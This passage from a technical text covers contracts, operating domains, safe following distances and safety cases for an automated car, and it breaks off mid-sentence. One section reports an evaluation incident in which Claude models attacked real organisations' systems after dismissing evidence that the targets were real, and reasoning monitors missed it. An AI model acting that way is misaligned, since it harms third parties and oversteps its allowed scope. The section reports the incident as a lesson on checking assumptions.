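Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) presented a way to check the station's timelines, the long task sequences that ground staff would send up. A program generates contracts from a timeline and simulates the timeline many times with random delays and command failures, and R2U2 checks each simulation. The team considered exhaustive model checking but expected the timelines to have too many states. Generating the contracts was straightforward, but interpreting the results was harder because a realistic timeline produces thousands of verdicts per simulation. The team lists better visualisation as future work.

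NASA has abandoned the station, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that hardware from its habitation module will go into three demonstration missions on the Moon. The project shows that engineers on a large spacecraft programme could write and run such contracts, but it is unknown whether the contracts would have prevented problems when the real modules were joined.

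### Computing contracts that involve time

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to requirements with "always" and "eventually", written in GR(1), the restricted form of temporal logic from the previous section. The difficult part is removing internal variables, such as the detector's error in the car example, because the exact result may no longer fit the GR(1) form. The method therefore accepts a conservative approximation, in which the assumption may be stronger than necessary and the guarantee weaker than it could be.

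They tested it on an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor commands a speed and the vehicle follows it. The supervisor's contract allows commands below 2 m/s when an obstacle is between 15 and 20 m away and no warning is active. The vehicle's contract assumes that a command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s. Composing the contracts revealed the mismatch by producing an assumption that appears in neither: if no warning is active, the obstacle must be at least 20 m away. Since warnings are never active beyond 15 m in this model, the assumption rules out every distance between 15 and 20 m. A car that approaches an obstacle slowly has to pass through that range, so on a real road the engineers would have to change one of the contracts.

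The composition and a quotient together took about a second, but the time grows quickly with the number of variables to remove. In one series of tests with true-or-false variables, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than 10 minutes. Numerical variables were easier, and all cases with up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. Extra "again and again" goals added little time to the new method, which took at most 0.36 seconds for up to eight such goals, whereas an exact method needed 62 seconds for five and more than 300 for six. The new method is less precise, however. On random problems with a non-trivial answer, the step that produces assumptions found the exact answer in only 35.3% of cases, and the step that produces guarantees did so in 78.6%.

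Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, start from requirements for individual components and search for assumptions that let all of them hold together. They use a component's *resilience*, the largest disturbance under which it still meets its requirement. For two components, the method works as follows:

1. Compute how much disturbance the first component can tolerate.
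2. Add a requirement that the second component never disturb it more than that.
3. Compute how much disturbance the second component can tolerate under its stricter requirement, and limit the first component accordingly.
4. Repeat until neither requirement changes.

If the procedure ends, the contracts are correct. For two components, the assumptions are also the weakest possible among those that set a single limit on the size of the disturbance. For three or more, an engineer has to decide how to divide the tolerable disturbance among the neighbours, and the resulting assumptions may be stricter than necessary. The largest test used a simulated power grid with five units, whose voltages had to be within 45 V of the nominal 450 V at the fifteenth time step. Smaller linear examples needed only three rounds.

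Kanno and colleagues studied how finely to divide a system. Their example has 12 pairs of water tanks in a ring, where each pump also feeds a tank in a neighbouring pair, and each pair has its own requirement in signal temporal logic. Pairs in the same group are planned together, and pumps outside the group are treated as unpredictable.

| Grouping | Lowest robustness value | Longest computation for a group |
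|---|---|---|
| 12 groups of one | −2.18 | 0.34 s |
| 3 groups of four | −1.76 | 5.28 s |
| 2 groups of six | 1.24 | 27.28 s |
| 1 group of twelve | 2.83 | 161.89 s |
| 4 groups, tailored to the requirements | 0.82 | 5.44 s |

A negative value means that some group couldn't guarantee its requirement. Plans for small groups are fast to compute, but they must allow for everything the neighbouring groups might do, which leaves too little room to guarantee the requirements. The tailored grouping works because every pair that receives water from a pump outside its group has a loose requirement. It is about 30 times faster than planning for all 12 together, but someone had to choose the group boundaries.

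Contracts can also make a proof manageable. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) splits the safety proof of a distributed database protocol used at MongoDB into one proof per component. No existing automatic method could handle the whole protocol, and the paper's method still needed some human help.

These tests involve at most a dozen components with known equations or rules. None includes a camera or a neural network, so they don't yet show that the methods would work for the automated car.

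### Guarantees that never apply

Any component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold. A more common problem is an assumption that can hold but rarely does. A detector's supplier could keep the 2 m figure on the data sheet but add the assumptions that there is no direct sunlight, the lens is clean and there are no reflections. Each added assumption makes the contract easier to satisfy and less useful to the buyer.

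Refinement prevents this if the buyer writes a contract first. The supplier's contract refines the buyer's only if it assumes no more than the buyer's does, so a supplier's contract that assumes "direct sunlight" does not refine a buyer's contract that assumes only "daylight". Without a contract from the buyer, engineers can at least record how often the supplier's assumption holds in use, for example by using R2U2's "inactive" verdict.

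Automatic methods can also produce empty contracts. Narter and colleagues give a small formula for which their method returns the assumption "false", although some satisfiable assumption would be sufficient. An engineer can't tell from this result alone whether the components are incompatible or the approximation was too coarse.

### Influences outside the interface and circular reasoning

Contracts describe only the variables they include. Suppose that hard braking tips the car's nose down and tilts the camera, so the detector overestimates the gap by 4 m. The reading rises above 20 m, the planner releases the brakes, and the car hits the one ahead. The derivation of the car's contract missed this possibility because it assumed a steady error, and no contract connects braking with the camera. Components can also affect each other through heat, vibration, a shared power supply or a shared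 processor.

A mathematical check of the contracts can't find an influence that the contracts leave out. Even Kanno and colleagues' theorem about correct decomposition takes as given which components affect which others. The Gateway team also saw a risk of unexpected behaviour between the Vehicle System Manager and the finished modules. The team intended contracts to reduce this risk, but still planned tests with the real module managers at the end.

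Once engineers know about the tilt, they can account for it in the contracts, for instance by having the detector assume gentle braking. But the planner already assumes that the detector's error is small, so each component's contract now depends on the other's behavior. If the car brakes hard and the error is large, neither assumption holds, so both components meet their contracts even though the car may crash.

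Kanno and colleagues give an exact test for such cases. In their test, an arrow runs from one component to another if the first can break the second's assumption about it. The contracts together ensure that every component meets its requirement if and only if each requirement is strict enough to satisfy the neighbours' assumptions and the arrows form no loop. In the original car, the arrows run from the detector and the brakes to the planner, so there is no loop. The tilt adds an arrow from the planner back to the detector, which creates one.

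The engineers could break the loop by making the detector accurate under any braking, perhaps with a sensor that corrects for the tilt. They could also treat the detector and the planner as one component, but they would lose the benefit of separate teams. An older solution keeps both assumptions but requires each component to maintain its guarantee for one step longer than its assumption has held. Both guarantees then hold at the first step, when neither depends on the other. If they hold up to some step, they must also hold at the next, so they hold for the whole run. This solution suits the car fairly well, because braking affects the camera only in later frames. However, each component has to meet the stronger condition, and Kanno and colleagues know of no method that constructs suitable controllers for temporal specifications in general.

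## Assumptions about the world outside the system

Composing the contracts of the detector, the brakes and the planner left three assumptions that no component can guarantee: daylight, a dry road, and a car ahead that brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The automated car may drive in daylight on a dry road, and it can refuse to drive in other conditions. The braking limit concerns what other people do within those conditions. The car can't choose who drives in front of it, so it has to handle any behaviour the limit allows.

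### Declaring the operating conditions

The declared conditions form the car's *operational design domain* (ODD). ISO (2023), the international standards body, specifies in its standard ISO 34503 how to describe one. The standard sorts conditions into three categories:

| Category | Some attributes in the standard | Possible entry for the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | type of road, lanes, surface, junctions | motorways with dry asphalt |
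| Environmental conditions | temperature, wind, rain, snow, dust, light, connectivity | no rain or snow, at least 1,000 lux of light |
| Dynamic elements | other road users, the vehicle itself | no cyclists or pedestrians, own speed up to 20 m/s |

An entry can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another, as in "up to 20 m/s on dry asphalt and 12 m/s on wet". The boundaries have to be objective, so an entry for light uses a level that a sensor can measure, such as 1,000 lux, because people can disagree about whether the light is good.

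ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions where people will use the car, and from the *current operational domain*, the conditions around it right now. If it sometimes rains on the motorway where people will use the car, rain is part of the target domain, whether or not the car can handle it. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD covers everything that may occur in the target domain. The car therefore needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD, such as slowing down and stopping on the hard shoulder.

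A fallback only helps if the car detects that it needs one. When a dry road becomes wet, the detector and the planner work as before, and only the stopping distance changes. If the car can't sense a condition like black ice, it needs a measurable substitute, such as an air temperature below 3 °C. The warning must also come early enough for the car to finish its fallback while it still has grip. ISO 34503 excludes monitoring requirements, so developers have to work them out from other sources.

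### How hard will the car ahead brake?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), Mobileye's model of careful driving. Its starting point is that a car surrounded by other cars cannot ensure that none of them hits it, so absolute safety is impossible. A driver who allowed for the most extreme actions of everyone else could not drive at all. RSS therefore assumes that other road users stay within certain bounds. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of rules that provably prevent collisions if drivers comply with them.

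The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ the rear car's reaction time, $a$ its highest acceleration during that time, $b_r$ the weakest braking it will then apply, and $b_f$ the hardest braking of the front car. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_r = 4$ m/s² and $b_f = 8$ m/s². The front car suddenly brakes:

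1. The rear car needs 0.5 s to react. It may be accelerating at that moment, because RSS allows a car at a safe distance to accelerate as it likes within its limits, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 = 10 + 0.25 = 10.25$ m.
2. Its speed is now $v_r + \rho a = 21$ m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it covers another $(v_r + \rho a)^2/2b_r = 441/8 \approx 55.1$ m before it stops.
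3. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops after $v_f^2/2b_f = 400/16 = 25$ m.
4. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances.

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With $a = 0$, this is the formula that Maierhofer and colleagues used for German motorways. Comparing only the stopping points is enough here because the rear car is never slower than the front car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the rear car were faster at first but braked harder, the gap could be smallest while both were still moving, and the formula could miss a collision. Even derivations this short need checking, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original derivation.

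If the engineers instead assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², its calculated stopping distance rises to 33.3 m and the required gap falls to 32.0 m. If the automated car keeps this gap but the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the front car stops after 25 m. The automated car then has 57.0 m of road but needs 65.4 m to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). This happens even though the automated car kept the prescribed distance, reacted in time and braked as hard as the formula required.

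The bound also affects who gets the blame. Under RSS, responsibility for a collision falls on whoever failed to respond as the rules require, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains. In the crash above, the automated car responded correctly, while the driver ahead may have braked hard for a child. Choosing a bound of 6 instead of 8 shortens the following distance by about 8 m but puts people at risk who had no say in the choice.

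The automated car's own braking also requires an assumption. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the environment all complicate the calculation of the required gap. On a 5% downhill slope, for example, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the required gap from 40.4 to 46.6 m. To allow for ice that limits its braking to 1 m/s² while the car ahead has full grip, the automated car would need a gap of about 206 m. Koopman and colleagues conclude that allowing for the worst case may severely restrict a vehicle, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety.

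If the operational design domain (ODD) excludes ice, the engineers can justify a minimum braking deceleration of 4 m/s² and a gap that other drivers will tolerate. Each bound in the formula therefore depends on the car's ability to recognise whether it is still inside its ODD.

### What the IEEE standards settle

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the international engineering association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of traffic scenarios. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build a safety model such as RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian near the road, who could jump in front of the car at any moment, but experienced drivers don't plan for every physically possible movement.

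For the automated car, this approach means that developers can't simply ignore how hard the car ahead might brake. They still have to choose between 6 and 8 m/s² themselves. IEEE 3321, which IEEE (2025) published as a recommended practice, offers guidance on making such choices:

- Developers identify the scenarios, operating conditions and road users that matter for their vehicle.
- They decide which assumptions apply, and update them as a situation develops. If brake lights come on two cars ahead, for instance, hard braking by the next car becomes more likely.
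- They choose values and validate them by examining how the safety model behaves with those values.

In the last step, a developer could compare the 32.0 m and 40.4 m gaps and count how often drivers in recorded traffic brake harder than each bound.

The amendment IEEE 2846a extends the original standard to more scenarios and road users, and IEEE specifically mentions lane changes. A status report from May 2026 lists it as newly published, with an approved draft on sale and the formal edition due that summer (IEEE, 2026). The report also lists eight companies with voting rights in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies have much of the relevant data, but some benefit if their cars are allowed to drive closer to others.

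IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The detector's 2 m error is one of these excluded errors. The 40.4 m refers to the true gap, so the controller has to keep a measured gap of at least 42.4 m to allow for the error.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor that checks only requirements can't detect when an assumption stops holding. Suppose rain begins while the automated car is following another vehicle at a safe distance. The gap hasn't changed and no braking deadline has passed, so a monitor that checks the gap and the braking reports no violation. It would first report one during an emergency stop, when the car no longer has enough room. A monitor that checks the assumption about grip could warn the car minutes earlier.

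Assumptions differ in how early a monitor can detect that they are false:

| Assumption | What could reveal that it is false | When |
|---|---|---|
| There is at least 1,000 lux of light | a light sensor | usually before it matters |
| The car can brake at 4 m/s² or more | a rain sensor, a thermometer, wheel slip under gentle braking | often before it matters, but not on a sudden patch of ice |
| The detector is off by at most 2 m | a radar that measures the same gap | within a few readings |
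| The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | a sudden drop in its speed | only while it is braking |

The warning in the last row comes too late to increase the gap, but it can still prompt the automated car to brake harder than the 4 m/s² in the formula. That figure is the least braking that the engineers count on, and a car on dry asphalt can usually exceed it. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² from a gap of 40.4 m, the automated car can avoid a collision by braking at about 4.4 m/s². Records of such events from many cars also show whether 8 m/s² was a realistic bound.

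Every warning that an assumption has failed needs a planned response that doesn't rely on that assumption. A car that has lost its grip on the road, for example, can't respond by braking hard. NASA's Mars helicopter had a similar problem on its last flights.

### A helicopter over featureless sand

Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing about 1.8 kg, flew on Mars from April 2021 until January 2024. It navigated with a downward-facing camera. Software tracked features such as pebbles from one image to the next and calculated the helicopter's movement from them. This method required flat ground with enough visible texture.

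Both assumptions were on record before the first flight. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the team looked for a flight zone that was flat but textured enough for the cameras, and that it examined every pebble in the airfield. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) had already listed sufficient texture as a general assumption of visual navigation and described an earlier Mars rover mission on which visual tracking failed because the terrain had too little.

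At first, the team also checked the assumptions before each flight. Flight 9, in July 2021, crossed an eroded crater, although the software treated all ground as flat. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* explains that the team could not remove this assumption when planning the flight, so they simulated the errors it would cause. They slowed the helicopter where it dipped into the crater and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 m. Ingenuity landed about 47 m from the centre. SciTechDaily describes a later software update that added elevation maps. These helped with slopes but could not make up for the lack of pebbles on bare sand.

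In December 2023, the Ingenuity helicopter's Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over, according to *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built it. The team's chief engineer told SpaceNews that the navigation was "starting to struggle" on that flight but stayed within past experience. On Flight 71, the trouble triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for. It seemed undamaged. The team then planned a short vertical hop to find out where it was, according to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024).

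About 20 seconds into this flight, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter hit the sand with a high sideways speed, and all four rotor blades snapped. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the lack of texture as the most likely explanation, though the data allow others.

The assumption about texture was therefore written down, and the team had checked it carefully at the first site. The software also monitored it to some extent, since trouble with tracking led to the emergency landing on Flight 71. The fallback was the weak point because a safe landing depended on velocity estimates from the navigation system that was failing. A helicopter for such terrain needs another way to measure its speed, or navigation that works with very few features, which is one of the investigators' recommendations.

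NASA had planned at most five flights for Ingenuity in 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 in almost three years, most of them beyond the site it was designed for. Accepting the risk of flying beyond pebbly ground made sense for an experimental aircraft with nobody on board, but a similar risk would be hard to defend for a car on a public road.

### A simulation with an open connection

Anthropic tests its Claude language models on exercises in which a model has to break into fictional computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. However, a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, and some models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three incidents in July, and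 the company found a fourth in August. An outside partner had built all the exercises.

Again, the assumption was written down, this time in the instructions to the model. But neither Anthropic nor its partner had checked it well enough to notice the open connection, which they discovered only when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

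Anthropic now wants the isolation to be verified before every evaluation, and it wants live monitoring that can stop a run. It also recommends replacing claims such as "You do not have internet access" with instructions such as "You should not access the internet". In Jackson's terms, this turns a statement about the environment into part of the specification. If a connection does exist, the claim gives a model no reason to stay off the internet, but the instruction still applies. The instruction works only if the model obeys it, so the isolation still needs checking.

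The models might have noticed the false assumption themselves. In July, Anthropic thought they had mistaken the real systems for simulated ones, arguably reasonably. It revised this account in September, after a closer investigation found that the models had tended to dismiss considerable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of one incident with stronger evidence, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real, but reruns suggested that this was partly luck.

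One set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A gap monitor that relies on the car's own detector fails in the same way. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

The people who set the task presumably also assumed that only simulated systems were part of the exercise, but the instructions did not specify which systems belonged to it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but decided that the company must be part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

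### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Engineers can check and monitor only the assumptions they have listed, so the dangerous ones may be those nobody thought to state. The two cases support this concern only in part. The assumptions about the texture of the ground and the isolation of the test environment were both recorded, so a longer list would not have been enough to prevent either failure. But the missing rule about which systems were in scope is a clear example of an unstated assumption, and two cases can't show how common these are.

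Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for them. One method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, goes through each command that a controller can give and considers how it could lead to harm. For the command "brake", part of the analysis might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Possible cause | Assumption to add |
|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't brake | the detector misses a car with bicycles on its back | the detector finds every kind of vehicle in the ODD |
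| It brakes without need | the detector mistakes a shadow for a car | the detector reports only real vehicles |
| It brakes too late | a busy processor delays the image | each image reaches the planner within 0.1 seconds |
| It stops braking too soon | hard braking tilts the camera, so the measured gap grows | the error stays below 2 m during hard braking |

The last row contains the link between braking and the camera that the contracts in the previous section left out. Someone who wonders why the brakes might release too early could well think of this link.

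The method supplies the questions, but the answers depend on what the people using it know about cameras, brakes and traffic. They have no way to know when the list of assumptions is complete. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended scope, and that other gaps probably remain.

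Some safeguards work even if nobody has identified the assumption that fails. A car that keeps a distance of 50 m instead of 40.4 m has almost 10 m in reserve for any cause, including those nobody has thought of. Lower speeds and several independent layers of defence work in a similar way. But all of these measures have drawbacks, and it is hard to judge how much reserve is enough without knowing what it must cover.

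Monitors can also reveal that an assumption is missing. Suppose the automated car stops 1 m behind another car, although the calculated minimum was 3 m. The records show that the controller met its specification and all listed assumptions held. If the records are right, either the calculation contains a mistake or it relied on a fact that isn't on the list. The engineers can then look for the cause without waiting for a crash.

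## Trace links from source to evidence

When the automated car stops 1 m behind another car instead of 3 m, its engineers have to go back through the calculation, the assumptions behind it and the tests behind each number. This is practical only if somebody recorded which of these depends on which. A *trace link* is a record that connects a requirement with its source, with more detailed statements meant to achieve it, or with the design, tests and evidence.

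Many tools draw every link as the same kind of arrow, although it can stand for three different claims:

- *Origin*: this came from that. The engineers wrote a braking requirement because of a hazard analysis.
- *Refinement*: this is meant to achieve that. The controller's braking rule is there to prevent collisions.
- *Evidence*: this shows that. A test report supports the 2 m bound on the detector's error.

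Only a refinement link can be a logical entailment between requirements. If both ends are formulas, a tool can check whether the lower-level requirements, together with the assumptions, entail the higher-level one. An origin link records where a requirement came from, and it can be correct even if the requirement does nothing to reduce the hazard. An evidence link usually leads to a finite number of tests, which can't entail a statement about every run. A proof can also serve as evidence, but it is about a model, and somebody still has to show that the model matches the car.

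Farrell and colleagues point out in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* that FRET users can declare any requirement the "parent" of any other without a check, so a link that looks like refinement may not be. They modelled some of a lung ventilator's parent-child pairs in Event-B, a formal method that supports proofs that a detailed model refines a more abstract one, and not all of the pairs fitted that relationship. One parent describes how a button press starts the ventilator once air, power and the breathing circuit are connected. Its child forbids connecting a patient during start-up and self-test. The child adds a new obligation and doesn't help to achieve the parent, so the link records only the child's position in the original document.

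### From a hazard to a test result

Suppose the hazard is that the car ahead brakes hard and the automated car brakes too late. The chain below uses the one-second deadline from earlier, with invented test figures:

| Item | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The car never hits the car ahead | origin: the hazard |
| Formula | $G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to F_{\le 2}\,\textit{full\_braking})$, with gap_unsafe meaning a measured gap below 40 m | refinement: the requirement |
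| Detector contract | In daylight, the measured gap is off by at most 2 m | refinement: the requirement |
| Test | Compare the detector with a laser on 3,000 daylight images, with gaps of up to 45 m | evidence: the detector contract |
| Result | The largest error is 1.8 m | evidence: the detector contract |

The formula and the detector contract entail the requirement only when combined with the brakes' contract, the assumption that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the other conditions of the earlier calculation. The 3 m remain only if all of these hold. A table that links the requirement to each statement separately doesn't show that it follows only from all of them together.

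Now suppose that recordings of traffic show drivers braking at 10 m/s². The car ahead then stops after 20 m instead of 25 m, and the automated car is 2 m short. The engineers can restore the 3 m by raising the threshold to 45 m, but they also have to revisit several links:

- The formula looks the same as before, but gap_unsafe has a new meaning, so they have to rerun every controller test that used 40 m.
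- A reading of 45 m can mean a true gap of 47 m, and the detector's test images stop at 45 m. The detector contract needs new evidence for cars further away.
- The brakes' contract and its tests are unaffected, and so is the link to the hazard.

The threshold connects the detector's images to how hard other drivers brake, but few people would expect that connection, so the images are easy to overlook. A tool could find the connection by listing everything linked to the changed assumption, but the list would also include the brake tests, so an engineer still has to decide what the change affects.

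### Refactoring requirements

Changing the threshold is harder if several requirements spell out "measured_gap < 40" instead of using a name. An engineer who misses one leaves two definitions of an unsafe gap in the same set of requirements. In *Towards Refactoring FRETish Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in their requirements for an aircraft engine controller. The definition of a sensor fault, which appeared in 8 of the 28 detailed requirements, changed during the project.

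Programmers deal with repeated code by *refactoring*, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, adapted four such techniques to FRETish. The one they applied to the engine controller, Extract Requirement, works as follows:

1. Create a new requirement with a descriptive name.
2. Copy the repeated condition into it.
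3. Replace the condition in the original requirements with the name.
4. Check that the revised requirement and the new one together mean the same as the original, or at least imply it.

The last step is possible because FRET translates each requirement into temporal logic. For the car, let $\varphi_{\text{old}}$ be the braking formula with the measured gap written out and $\varphi_{\text{new}}$ the version with the name. The two are interchangeable if the following holds on every run:

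$$G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \leftrightarrow \textit{measured\_gap} < 40) \;\to\; (\varphi_{\text{new}} \leftrightarrow \varphi_{\text{old}})$$

The definition must classify gaps below 40 m as unsafe and all other gaps as not unsafe. Without the second part, a controller could treat every gap as unsafe and satisfy "whenever the gap is not unsafe, the car returns to its cruising speed" without ever speeding up.

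In the engine controller's requirements, extraction reduced 132 copies of nine definitions to one copy each, and the number of requirements fell from 42 to 39. Luckcuck and colleagues then compared the old and new formulas with Spot, a library for temporal logic. Of 30 requirements, 24 were equivalent to the originals. The other six were stricter because each had covered one control objective, such as how quickly the engine settles after a change, and now covered all three. A controller that meets the stricter version also meets the original, but an old test of settling time no longer covers the whole requirement it is linked to. Luckcuck and colleagues replaced the detailed expressions with true-or-false variables for the comparison, so they could confirm the logical structure but not catch a mistyped number.

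Mu-FRET, a version of FRET from Maynooth University, automates these steps. According to Sheridan's *Refactoring in Requirements Engineering*, the tool extracts a definition only if the model checker NuSMV confirms that the meaning stays the same. In April 2025, the other refactorings still lacked this check. When a user renames a parent requirement, Mu-FRET also updates the links from its children, which in FRET keep pointing to the old name.

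Equivalent formulas can come from different sources. *Plenty to FRET About*, a paper on a robot that helps people dress, notes that merging overlapping requirements would lose their links to the hazard analysis, and suggests using Mu-FRET to let one requirement refer to another instead. A model checker would not detect this loss if the merger preserved the meaning, because it has no information about where the requirements came from.

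### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw one. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution* points to evidence. Further symbols hold the context, the assumptions and the justification for a strategy. Part of the car's safety case could look like this:

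- **Goal:** the car never hits the car ahead.
  - **Context:** motorways in daylight, dry asphalt, speeds up to 20 m/s.
  - **Strategy:** calculate both stopping distances from the components' contracts.
    - **Assumption:** the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².
    - **Goal:** full braking starts within 1 second of a reading below 40 m. **Solution:** a model checker's report on the controller.
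    - **Goal:** the detector is off by at most 2 m. **Solution:** results on 3,000 images.
    - **Goal:** the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². **Solution:** track tests.

The strategy gives an explicit reason why the smaller goals together are enough, which the table of links lacked. The assumption appears beside the step that uses it, so an engineer who learns of drivers braking at 10 m/s² can see which calculation to redo. GSN also has a symbol for a goal that nobody has supported yet, whereas a missing row in a table is easy to overlook.

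But the boxes contain ordinary English, and drawing an arrow doesn't make the argument valid. The example covers speeds up to 20 m/s, yet its calculation assumes both cars travel at exactly that speed. A reviewer has to notice this mismatch, unless the engineers also write the step as formulas and have a tool check the entailment.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have long required trace links. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, accept the DO-178C standard as the way to show that aircraft software meets their rules. For critical software, developers have to link requirements to code and tests, and code back to requirements. The links back help reviewers find code that nobody asked for. Developers also run the tests derived from the requirements and measure which code runs. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing,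 or the code shouldn't be there.

The United Nations' rules on automated driving put more weight on the argument. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 and built them around a safety case. The forum wrote two texts to suit different legal systems. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale; GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

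The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the January draft of the global text, which requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical limits, so a manufacturer has to derive its own thresholds, such as the 40 m, and defend them in a safety case that shows the car is free from unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. After sale, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, report safety-relevant events and use them to update its hazard analysis. A report of someone braking at 10 m/s² should therefore lead the automated car's engineers to re-examine their assumption.

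This gives manufacturers freedom but leaves authorities with a difficult judgement. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission still included testing the suitability of safety cases and generating evidence among the items needing further consideration. National rules may also differ. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the working group in January that its own regulation would add more detailed provisions. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start a process for adopting the text but can decline if they give the reason in writing.

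### Where the code stops

In the car's controller, a reviewer can point to the line that compares the measured gap with 40 m. The detector has no such line for "find every car within 50 m". Its behaviour comes from very many weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that measuring which code the tests exercise becomes useless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single image can give 100% coverage.

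EASA's guidance papers on machine learning and ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard by the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, replace the missing links with links to data and training:

| Ordinary software | Learned component |
|---|---|
| Detailed requirements for the code | Requirements for the data, such as complete coverage of the operating conditions and correct labels |
| Code written to meet them | A record of the data and training runs that produced this version of the model |
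| Tests derived from requirements | Performance on independent data that reflect operational conditions |
| A check that the tests exercise the code | A check that the data have no critical gaps |

EASA also wants evidence that the model doesn't get worse when engineers move it from the training computers to the aircraft. EASA calls these activities together *learning assurance*.

So far, both bodies limit how critical a learned component can be. Aviation software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets the same limit for its first edition, and covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before use. A detector whose errors could kill people would probably be too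 critical for either.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot on ED-324 and aimed to publish it in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. EASA is turning its guidance into rules, as the EU's AI Act requires. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Developers who follow it similarly derive safety requirements for an AI system, manage its data against those requirements and support the result with an assurance argument.

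### What a link to data proves

Suppose the detector misses cars with bicycles on the back. The engineers add 500 images of such cars to the training set and link them to the requirement to detect every kind of vehicle. The link records why they collected the images, but it doesn't show whether the network learned from them. To find out, they could train a second version without the images and compare the two versions on new pictures of cars with bicycles on the back.

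A link to a test set provides evidence, but for a weaker statement than the one in the contract. If none of $n$ independent test images shows an error above 2 m, the share $p$ of such errors satisfies, with 95% confidence,

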